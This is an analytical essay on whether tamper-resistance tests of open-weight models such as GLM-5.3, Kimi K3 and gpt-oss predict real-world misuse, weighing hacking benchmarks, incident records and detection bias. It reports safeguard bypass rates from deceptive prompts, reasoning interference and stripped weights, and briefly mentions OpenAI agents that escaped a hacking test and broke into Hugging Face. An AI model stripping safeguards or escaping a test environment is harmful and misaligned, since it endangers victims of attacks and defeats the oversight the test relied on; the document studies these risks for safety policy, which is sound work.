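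The safeguard and its test score are the same in every row. In the first row, the safeguard prevents nothing because the hacker was never going to use the model. In the second, the hacker goes back to an assistant that often refuses, which makes the crime less likely to succeed. In the last, the safeguard doesn't protect the victim, though it does protect the developer's reputation.

For hacking, the summer of 2026 looked most like the last row. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help build attacks even with its safeguards intact. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against guarded Claude models. Putting a much stronger safeguard on a comparable open-weight model would have had little effect on hackers who could use GLM instead.

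A safeguard on biology knowledge might work better, if few other capable models would give the same help. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison, so developers can't assume that the alternatives are safer in biology without testing them.

A forecast of misuse therefore needs a list of the other models an attacker could use, with an estimate of how capable and well guarded each one is. This list goes out of date quickly. A developer that tested a model for hacking in June 2026 would have compared it with GLM-5.2. By the end of August, attackers could download GLM-5.3 instead, so misuse of the tested model could have fallen sharply even if its safeguards were useless.

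## What tests said before release and what misuse followed

Open-weight models are seldom tested for tamper resistance before release, so there are few forecasts to compare with later misuse. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was the only published case Casper and colleagues knew of in which a developer had adversarially fine-tuned a frontier open-weight model before releasing it. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the Chinese releases that caused much of the alarm in 2026, do not seem to have added a second case. Outsiders tested all three, but mostly after release and usually without altering the weights.

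The table lists the main published tests of the four models. Irregular is a security company, and Japan's AI Safety Institute is a government body like AISI and CAISI.

| Model and date of weights | Tester | When | What the published results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 5, 2025 | OpenAI, the developer | Before release | Ability after malicious fine-tuning |
| GLM-5.2, June 16, 2026 | CAISI | Three weeks after | Ability, and refusals under prompting |
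| Kimi K3, July 27, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Before the weights came out | Hacking ability and refusals |
| GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | Z.ai, the developer | Before the weights came out | Ability |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | September 17 | Hacking ability |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, a competitor | September 29 | Hacking ability, and refusals with and without tampering |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | By October 30 | Hacking ability of the official model |
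| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | October 30 | Ability to write attack code |

Of these tests, only OpenAI's used altered weights and took place before release. Anthropic also tested an altered copy of GLM-5.3, but about a month after the model became available for anyone to download.

### What the rules require

No law in force seems to require a tamper-resistance test by name. The closest is the European Union's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model that poses "systemic risk", but the Act leaves open whether testers must alter the weights. Under the EU's more specific code of practice of July 2025, developers who sign the safety chapter promise safeguards that withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.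 Signing is voluntary, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

American rules require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models before release, focused on hacking ability.

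Companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its "High" threshold. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them. The promise didn't specify a test, so a developer could keep it without trying to remove a safeguard. Tech Against Terrorism has called for developers to test whether refusals still work after attempts to remove them before publishing weights, and thinks a competent team could do this in a few weeks.

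### Sixteen months of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might slightly increase the biological help available from open-weight models, and that malicious training hardly improved its hacking ability. In both cases, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the refusals, in effect setting S, the chance of getting a copy without safeguards, at 100%. This assumption was correct, as copies without refusals were on Hugging Face within weeks.

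OpenAI's forecast about biology is much harder to check. There is no public record of a biological attack that used gpt-oss, which fits the forecast but would also fit a far more pessimistic one. If one forecaster had put the chance of a publicly known attack with the model at 0.1% a year and another at 2%, they would have given probabilities of 99.9% and 97.3% that 16 months would pass without one. The lack of a known attack therefore shifts the odds between them by less than 3%. For events this rare, a clean record will provide almost no evidence about a test for decades.

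Three weeks after the release, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to run on a language model. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used the smaller gpt-oss model through Ollama to write scripts on the victim's machine. Researchers at New York University then recognized it as their laboratory prototype. ESET had seen no sign of an actual attack, so anyone counting incidents from the first headlines would have wrongly counted PromptLock as misuse.

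The prototype is still relevant to the forecast because it got its scripts from the model by prompting, without malicious training. Refusals did not prevent this, just as they had not in OpenAI's own hacking tests, so even a perfectly tamper-resistant gpt-oss could have run the same program.

### GLM-5.2 and the effect of framing

Z.ai published no hacking or safeguard scores when it released GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For three weeks, the public had to rely mainly on the reactions of security researchers and the press. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic ability at about half the running cost.

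CAISI got less dramatic results with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and earns credit in steps, from triggering a crash up to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight hacking model at the time, but CAISI rated it equal to a closed model from February.

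CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse hacking requests. The model refused most of the thirty requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but state no such purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, which ran for as many as 300 turns each.

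Hackers have no reason to tell a model that they are breaking the law, so the ten tasks are closer than the thirty requests to what they would ask for. A developer who ran only the thirty requests would still have had a reassuring score to publish.

All of these tests relied on prompting. CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers but did not test a copy with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. The model never refused requests to build attacks, so the lower bound there was already about as high as it could go. It still refused some sensitive biology questions, so removing its refusals could increase the help it gives in biology. The size of that increase is unclear because CAISI graded the biology answers for detail but not for accuracy.

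In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, joshuasaxe181906 argued that a model of this standard, run privately, would let criminals manage teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in with little attention. This is a forecast of criminal behaviour, which the tests did not attempt.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in. This defensive use is the best-known event involving the model by name so far. No security company seems to have publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.2. Someone who had read only the test results might have expected the reverse, since the model would build attacks for anyone who asked.

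### Kimi K3 and an eleven-day window

Kimi K3 is the only case where governments tested the model before its weights came out. Its developer, Moonshot, began offering the model online on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment between those dates.

In testing, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks.

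This result supports the forecast that publishing Kimi K3 would add little to what attackers could already do at the hardest tasks, but not the same forecast for easier ones. The count of zero leaves out partial progress. When Z.ai ran ExploitBench with partial credit a few weeks later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, ahead of GLM-5.2.

No serious attack seems to have been publicly linked to Kimi K3 either. That is consistent with the assessment, but it could also have other causes. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so very few people can run it privately, whatever its refusals are like. It was also the best open-weight model for hacking for only about a month. A criminal who wanted such a model in September would have chosen GLM-5.3, so any low rate of misuse after that would reflect the competition as much as Kimi K3 itself.

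A bad test result during the eleven-day window could still have changed the decision to publish the weights. But eleven days is very little time to prepare an attack on the safeguards of such a large model. When Moonshot released the weights, nobody outside the company knew how the model would behave with its safeguards removed.

### GLM-5.3 before and after its weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but said it would delay the weights by two weeks because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to publish at once. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

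The published scores from this period measured ability. GLM-5.3 earned 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* relates that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and had not intended such a jump in its ability to exploit them. It also gives the size of the full model as 753 billion parameters. (The version with 320 billion is a smaller sibling, GLM-5.3 Flash.)

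On August 17, before the weights were released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably speed up the growth of threats. Anthropic published the most detailed test six weeks later. Both companies compete with Z.ai, so Anthropic's numbers are worth checking against someone else's.

Z.ai's pre-release figures for GLM-5.3's hacking ability were a good forecast of what a rival developer and two governments later found. Anthropic ran 410 attempts at ExploitBench (ten per flaw) and found that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 and Mythos Preview in 56. Two equally capable models would often differ by six through chance. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the two set-ups may differ. On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most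 capable open-weight model for hacking so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than double its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Models succeeded less often on harder tests. Vonk reports that in 100 tasks built from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic interprets the increase from zero to 4% as crossing a threshold. The increase is small in absolute terms, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can keep trying, and one working attack may be enough.

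The range of 64% to 100% that Fasano and colleagues reported covers three methods, which *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) lists separately. A deceptive prompt got the model to help 64% of the time, interference with its written reasoning 92%, and a copy stripped of its safeguards 100%. Only the last method depends on tampering with the weights. Even if Z.ai had built a perfect tamper-resistant safeguard and changed nothing else, the deceptive prompt would still have worked in about two-thirds of cases. The simulation executed no code, so these percentages measure how often the model would take part in an attack, not how often the attack would have succeeded.

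Irregular's test of the official GLM-5.3 supports the same conclusion. It used 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

Irregular also found a reason to discount some of the scores for finding flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find, and in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which won't help an attacker against unfamiliar software. But memory can't explain all of the model's results. In a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that reads files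 from a visitor's computer.

None of these testers predicted how many attacks would occur or when. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious people, which could be true even if nobody used those capabilities.

### The quiet month after GLM-5.3

In an October 6 post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Nathan Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert infers that the world would probably have coped if Mythos itself had leaked as an open-weight model, with incidents rising faster than they already were but not jumping suddenly. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

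Lambert adds that, according to public information, most existing attacks involving AI used closed models, not open ones. In July, for example, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, though this was not a case of misuse.

The usual reply is that harm takes time to come to light and much of it never does. An investigator first has to discover a break-in, then work out that an AI model helped, then identify the model. Companies that run commercial assistants can search their own records for suspicious customers, yet Anthropic's September 2026 report described some operations that dated back to December 2025. A private copy of GLM-5.3 leaves no such records. Misuse is easier to detect in closed models, which could also explain part of Lambert's comparison of open and closed models.

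The strength of this reply depends on how likely an attack is to come to light. Suppose that by October 6 criminals had used GLM-5.3 in six serious break-ins. If each had a 5% chance of being discovered, published and traced to the model by then, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 74% (0.95⁶). If each had a 50% chance, it would be under 2%. Lambert's evidence would be strong at 50% but is very weak at 5%, which seems much closer to the truth five or six weeks after release.

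Lambert has a better answer to the more extreme warnings. A wave of attacks that shut down hospitals or banks would be visible even if no one identified the software behind it, so its absence is evidence against a sudden leap. It is weaker evidence against a gradual rise, or against data thefts that the victims have not noticed. Blanco notes that Lambert concedes having much to learn about how cybersecurity works and expects the real answer to take years.

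Another possibility, awkward for both sides, is that little happened because people acted on the warnings. Defenders had spent months repairing flaws found with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived. If those repairs prevented attacks, the forecast of danger could have been right about a world without them, but a count of attacks would make it look wrong. The capability is cheap enough to use, since one working attack on a publicly disclosed flaw cost Anthropic's researchers $20.40.

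### Attacks traced to open-weight models

Investigators have identified the open-weight model used in a few attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that emails sent to government officials carried malware it called LAMEHUG. The malware used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting files and information about the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Google later described LAMEHUG as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

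The attacker did not need to remove Qwen's safeguards, because listing the files in a folder is an ordinary request. The program sent that request to a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face. The hacker whom Unit 42 caught using DeepSeek also relied on a hosted service. Safeguards inside the weights do not seem to have hindered the attacker in either case, so a tamper-resistance test would not have helped predict the misuse.

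Two cases can't establish a pattern, and these are probably not typical. A hosted model is easier to identify than one on a private machine, because the malicious program has to contain the model's address. Such investigations would miss criminals who run models stripped of their safeguards on their own machines.

It is unclear whether another reported attack involved an open-weight model. In August 2026 the security company Dream found that "open-source AI agents" had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios, which does not name a model. An agent is a program that gives a model tools and a task, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model as easily as on an open one.

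### Image generators and a safeguard that users avoided

The record of harm is much clearer for image generators. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter for explicit images that anyone running the model could switch off. This filter was the main safeguard and was separate from the model's weights, so there was little tamper resistance to test, and there is no sign that anybody tested it.

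A year later the Internet Watch Foundation found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The Foundation also counted a steeply rising number of videos. These figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, and they don't identify the model behind each item. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight generators are the most common tools for making such material, so open-weight models account for a good deal of it.

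The evidence is better here partly because the model's output is itself illegal, so an analyst can document an offence by finding an image. Malicious code or advice on explosives may pass between several people before it does any harm, and by then it may be impossible to tell where it came from.

Stable Diffusion also provides something close to a natural experiment. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0, trained on data from which it had filtered most explicit images, a knowledge safeguard of the same general kind as the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Many users disliked the result, and within weeks the company released a new version with a looser filter. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2023 that the older version 1.5 remained the popular choice for explicit images.

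Misuse could continue on version 1.5 however version 2.0 would have scored on a tamper-resistance test, because nobody could recall the version 1.5 weights. A poor score for version 1.5 would have been a correct warning, but it would not have indicated the scale of misuse, which depended on how many people wanted such images and how easy volunteers made the software to use.

### Terrorist plots and the tools behind them

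Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but these links do not show that AI caused the deaths or that the attacks would have failed without it. The published totals do not separate open-weight models from commercial assistants, so the number of cases that involved open weights is unknown and could be zero.

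The most publicized individual cases involve well-known products. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police. The attack did not require a model with its safeguards removed.

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark suggests that people did not need open weights to get help. It tested 23 open-weight and four closed models, all after release. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, were the safest, followed closely by MiniMax, which is also open-weight. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what the testers could find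 publicly.

The tracker's totals can't be used to check whether models that scored as more compliant turn up in more plots, and differences in popularity would distort the comparison anyway. Suppose a commercial assistant has 100 times as many users as a stripped model and helps would-be attackers one time in ten, while the stripped model always helps. If equal shares of their users are planning violence, the assistant will appear in ten times as many cases. The ratio would be smaller if people with violent plans sought out stripped models, as some experts expect, but the totals don't show whether they do.

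## What the record of misuse misses, and how the prediction could be checked

To find out whether a tamper-resistance test predicts misuse, researchers have to compare its scores with a measure of misuse. The most obvious measure is the number of publicly recorded cases, which depends on both how many cases occur and how easy they are to detect.

### Which cases come to light

Providers of commercial assistants can search their logs for misuse, but those logs don't cover private copies of open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that open-weight models are hard to trace once versions of them spread.

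Cases can also take years to become public. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews in 2025 and early 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said they had begun using AI years before. According to *the handler was the app* (dexteringram), the study behind the article rests on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one episode, a commander asked a chatbot how his fighters' motorbikes could jump the trenches around army bases, and the fighters later took a base. A provider's filter would probably have classed the question as a harmless one about stunts.

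Delays like this make new models look safer than old ones. Suppose half of all cases become known within a year of the misuse, half of the rest in the year after, and so on. If criminals misuse two models equally often, the record will contain about 46% of the cases for a model released two years ago but only 15% for one released six months ago. The newer model will appear to be misused a third as often per month. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models at the same age.

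Many reports of misuse don't name the model, and those that attract attention tend to describe something new or strange. The motorbike story, for example, is easy to retell. Juelich also describes Boko Haram using AI in its day-to-day operations, which is less striking but may account for more of the use.

Even with better detection, the record would not include kinds of attack that nobody has tried, so a test could match every recorded case and still miss them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios so that probabilities can be assigned to them.

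### How the record can reverse the truth

In the invented example below, open-weight models help with two and a half times as many crimes as commercial assistants do.

| Invented example | Commercial assistants | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in which a model helped | 400 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone discovers the use of AI | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that the report then identifies the model | 80% | 20% |
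| Crimes on record | 96 | 10 |

On record, commercial assistants appear in nearly ten times as many crimes as open-weight models.

The record can also show a false trend. If safeguards on commercial models become stricter and half of the 400 crimes committed with those models move to open-weight models, the true total stays at 1,400. But the recorded total falls by 43%, from 106 to 60, because people seldom detect crimes committed with open-weight models.

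Researchers could correct for this if they knew the detection rates. In the example, 1% of open-weight cases reach the record (5% × 20%). If researchers knew only that this share was between 0.5% and 5%, the ten recorded cases could represent anywhere from 200 to 2,000 crimes, and researchers could not tell which kind of model criminals used more.

Comparing open-weight models only with one another removes part of the problem, but detection rates differ among them too. Criminals can run a small model at home, but most need a hosting company to run a very large one, and that company may keep logs. The large model could therefore have more recorded misuse even if it is actually misused less.

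### When every model fails the test

Even a perfect record of misuse would tell us little about whether the tests predict it if all the models had similar scores. A company that hires only people with top marks on an aptitude test may find that the marks don't predict who does the job well, because its employees' marks barely differ. Psychologists call this restriction of range. If every model has exactly the same score, the correlation between scores and misuse can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores.

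When the scores differ slightly, a standard formula gives the correlation a study should expect:

**r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)**

- **ρ** (rho) is the correlation across models with a wide range of scores.
- **u** is the spread of scores in the study divided by the spread in that wide range, both measured as standard deviations.
- **r** is the correlation within the study.

The formula assumes that misuse rises steadily with the score and scatters equally around the trend. The table uses a generous ρ of 0.6 and a wide-range standard deviation of 0.25, roughly that of scores spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.9. The last column gives the number of releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level.

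| Standard deviation of scores | Expected correlation | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 0.125 | 0.35 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | About 350 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | About 8,700 |

Current models belong near the bottom of the table. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in TamperBench had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Changing the grader can move a score by more than that range.

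Even with widely spread scores, a real study would need more than 20 releases because it would have to adjust for each model's popularity, ability, size, age and availability through hosting companies. A common rule of thumb is ten cases per factor, or about 60 releases for these five factors and the test score. If the correlation (ρ) were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the study would need about 90 releases.

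A study of whether tamper-resistance tests predict misuse would need to adjust for model size in particular. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the "safety gap", the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and without them, widens as models grow. Larger models are also more capable, so without that adjustment the study could mistake the effect of capability for the effect of weak safeguards.

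A shortage of tests need not prevent such a study, because published weights remain available and outsiders can test old releases. They would have to use only attacks known at the time of release, because nobody could have forecast misuse from a score that depended on later attacks. Finding models with strong safeguards would be harder. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organization, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would widen the range of scores, but they are small research models that would be of little interest to criminals.

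### Timing the first stripped copy

Researchers could run some checks without a record of crimes. The most practical is to forecast how soon a working copy of a model with its refusals removed will appear, then compare the forecast with what happens. Before release, the developer would publish a forecast such as "a 70% chance that a working copy without refusals is public within 14 days". Researchers would then download each copy said to have no refusals and check that it complies with harmful requests and keeps most of the original's ability, since labels like "uncensored" are unreliable. After 30 or 40 releases, they could see whether forecasts of 70% came true about 70% of the time.

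This would test whether laboratory attacks predict what volunteers achieve in public, which bears on S, the chance of obtaining a copy without safeguards. Its main weakness is that the wait also depends on how often people try. If people make 50 attempts a week on a popular model and each has a 2% chance of success, the average wait is one week. With one attempt a week on an obscure model and a 50% chance of success, the average wait is two weeks. The obscure model's safeguard is far weaker but lasts twice as long, and a model that nobody tries to strip will look perfectly secure.

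Researchers could count failed attempts, but people seldom publish those. A cash prize for the first working copy of each model with its safeguards removed would make the effort spent on attacking each model more equal. The rules would have to keep winning entries private so that the prize didn't fund the release of models people could misuse.

A prize would not help if stripped copies of every model appeared within a few days, because the outcomes would then also have a restricted range. Researchers would have to measure the wait in hours or measure how much work it took to strip each model.

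### Counting downloads and improving incident reports

Download counts come closer to measuring use. Researchers could calculate what share of a model's downloads are of copies with the safeguards stripped out, which removes some of the effect of the model's popularity. If that share were no lower for models with better test scores, the scores would not even predict how widely stripped copies spread.

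Download counts don't show why people download a model, and automated programs can inflate them. If Hugging Face removed a stripped model and people got it elsewhere, its recorded downloads would stop while its use continued.

Incident reports document actual harm, but they need more detail. A useful report would include the model and version, whether the criminal used it privately or through a hosting company, whether anyone had altered its safeguards, and how confident the investigator is in each answer. Even a few dozen such reports could show how much misuse involves tampering. If criminals used the unaltered model in nine cases out of ten, a perfect tamper-resistant safeguard could have affected at most a tenth of the cases.

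More detailed reports would still overrepresent the cases that are easiest to investigate. They also depend on someone looking for the misuse. Hadley notes that US agreements on testing models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and sees no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

### Tracing a model after a crime

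Investigators who have only a suspicious email or program may try to identify the model that wrote it from the text. Some developers can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output or weights. Casper and colleagues report that current output watermarks can become undetectable after someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it, merges it with another or deletes some of its weights. Volunteers often compress stripped copies so that they run on ordinary computers.

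Investigators can learn more from a seized computer. They can identify an exact copy of a published model by matching its digital fingerprint to the original's. For altered copies, researchers have developed "heritage inference", which compares models' weights to work out whether one descends from another. Mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, but checking one seized model against a few likely parents would take only a few.

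According to Casper and colleagues, current methods for tracing a model's origin don't handle models merged from several parents and struggle when someone deliberately hides the origin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models and what they do as a research priority.

A seized computer may also hold saved conversations, since some programs for running models locally keep a history. Searching seized computers is probably the best way to learn what people do with private copies of a model. Police could examine every device from one type of case, such as all ransomware arrests in a country over a year, and record which models and AI accounts they find. Because cases would be included whether or not they were publicized, the results could give a rough estimate of C, the chance that an attacker chooses a particular model.

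The sample would still include only people the police had caught, and careful criminals encrypt or delete their files. Having a stripped model also doesn't prove that someone used it in a crime. If 8% of arrested hackers had one but so did 6% of ordinary programmers, finding one on a hacker's laptop would be weak evidence that it was used in the crime.

Two separate lists of cases can also help estimate how many are missing. Ecologists use this method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

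**N = (n₁ × n₂) / m**

Suppose the police list 40 crimes involving open-weight models, security companies list 60, and four crimes are on both lists. The estimate is then 600 crimes, although only 96 are on record. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a crime more likely to be on the other. But conspicuous crimes tend to end up on both, which makes the estimate too low.

### Learning from staged releases

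A developer can learn about misuse before publishing a model's weights by releasing the model in stages. It first gives a small group access, then offers the model through its own servers, and publishes the weights last. While the model runs on those servers, the developer can compare what people ask for with the requests in its tests.

The developer can also offer fine-tuning as a service during this stage. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using the service to study misuse would usually not want to restrict the training data. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data, so the developer would see more realistic attacks. It could then check whether the attack budgets and datasets in its tests resemble what people actually use.

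The obvious weakness is that a careful criminal will wait for the weights. A short stage makes waiting easy, and Kimi K3's lasted only eleven days. There are technical ways to extend it, but Casper and colleagues describe serious problems with each:

- The developer can keep part of the model on its servers while users run the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.
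- The developer can publish encrypted weights that work only with inputs it has encrypted itself. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading open-weight models.
- The developer can tie the model to particular secure hardware, which many users won't have.

None of the documentation that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned a staged release. The later delays for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that developers will sometimes accept one.

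A developer could get stronger evidence by releasing several similar models and choosing at random which of them get a new safeguard. Random choice would, on average, balance the models' popularity and ability between the two groups. But attackers could switch to the unprotected models, which would exaggerate the safeguard's benefit, as in the first invented example of fraudsters. Researchers would therefore have to measure total misuse as well as the difference between the groups.

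### Taking attack budgets from real criminals

Testers usually choose an attack budget based on their own resources or on earlier papers. They could base it on observed criminals instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling likely attackers before an open-weight release. It also raises the concern that evaluations may be better at revealing risks than at showing that a model is safe. Realistic profiles could help, because a developer could report which attackers a safeguard stops, not only that experts broke it.

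Suppose researchers study 50 people convicted of computer crimes involving open-weight models and find that 40 used a model as downloaded, eight ran an automatic tool to remove refusals, and two did their own fine-tuning. A test limited to fine-tuning would simulate what only two of the 50 did. A more representative test would give its attackers the same mixture of tools, time and money as the 50 people had, then report how many attackers got useful help from the model.

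The profiles would describe people who were caught and who often used tools from a year or two earlier. AI agents now do technical work that those people could not have done, so the budgets would need regular updates.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on October 15, 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. It also describes two hypothetical scenarios and considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. Its authors include Antonia Juelich and Stephen Casper, whose work on open-weight models appears throughout the research on tamper resistance.

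In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026), Casper says he expects a major biological, chemical or cyber attack by people using either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds.

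To test the expectation about the type of attack, analysts have to count all major terrorist attacks that involve AI. If they counted only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, the expectation could not be proved wrong. Boko Haram used a chatbot to plan motorbike jumps, for example. A similar raid could kill more than 50 people with ordinary weapons, and analysts might leave it out of the narrower count.

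The forecast about the model is more relevant to tamper resistance but harder to prove wrong. It would be wrong only if the attacker had used a well-safeguarded closed model, and after a major attack, few people would call the model that helped well safeguarded. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. If that means all four are poorly safeguarded, the forecast would hold for nearly any model a terrorist might use.

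For the forecast to be a real test, the forecasters would have to define "poorly safeguarded" in advance, for example by a compliance rate on a named set of requests. They could also give separate probabilities for an open-weight model and a closed one. A forecast about tampering would also have to give the probability that, if attackers use an open-weight model, someone will have altered its safeguards. Investigators could check this from a seized device, but perhaps not in any other way.

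Each of the nine predictions needs a probability, a definition of each term, a named panel to judge the evidence and a date for the panel's decision. The panel could then calculate a Brier score for each prediction, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

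The predictions concern the first major attack, so each will be scored at most once, and one outcome can't show whether a forecaster is reliable. Asking the same questions about smaller attacks would provide more outcomes sooner, but people who carry out small attacks may not choose the same models as people who plan large ones.

The judges also need a rule for evidence that arrives late. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether such an attack would occur before 2025 and use a language model "in some important way". The 132 forecasters put the chance at 0.4%, and the question resolved "No" on the last day of 2024. The answer shows that no such attack was publicly known by then. Someone may still discover one from 2024, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "important".

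Some other forecasts would have to be more specific before anyone could score them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A scoreable version might predict that average deaths per attack in 2028 will be no more than 20% above the average for the previous five years. Checking this would be easier than checking the Belfer Center's forecast because it wouldn't require knowing which models terrorists used, but the result could not show whether open-weight safeguards had made any difference.
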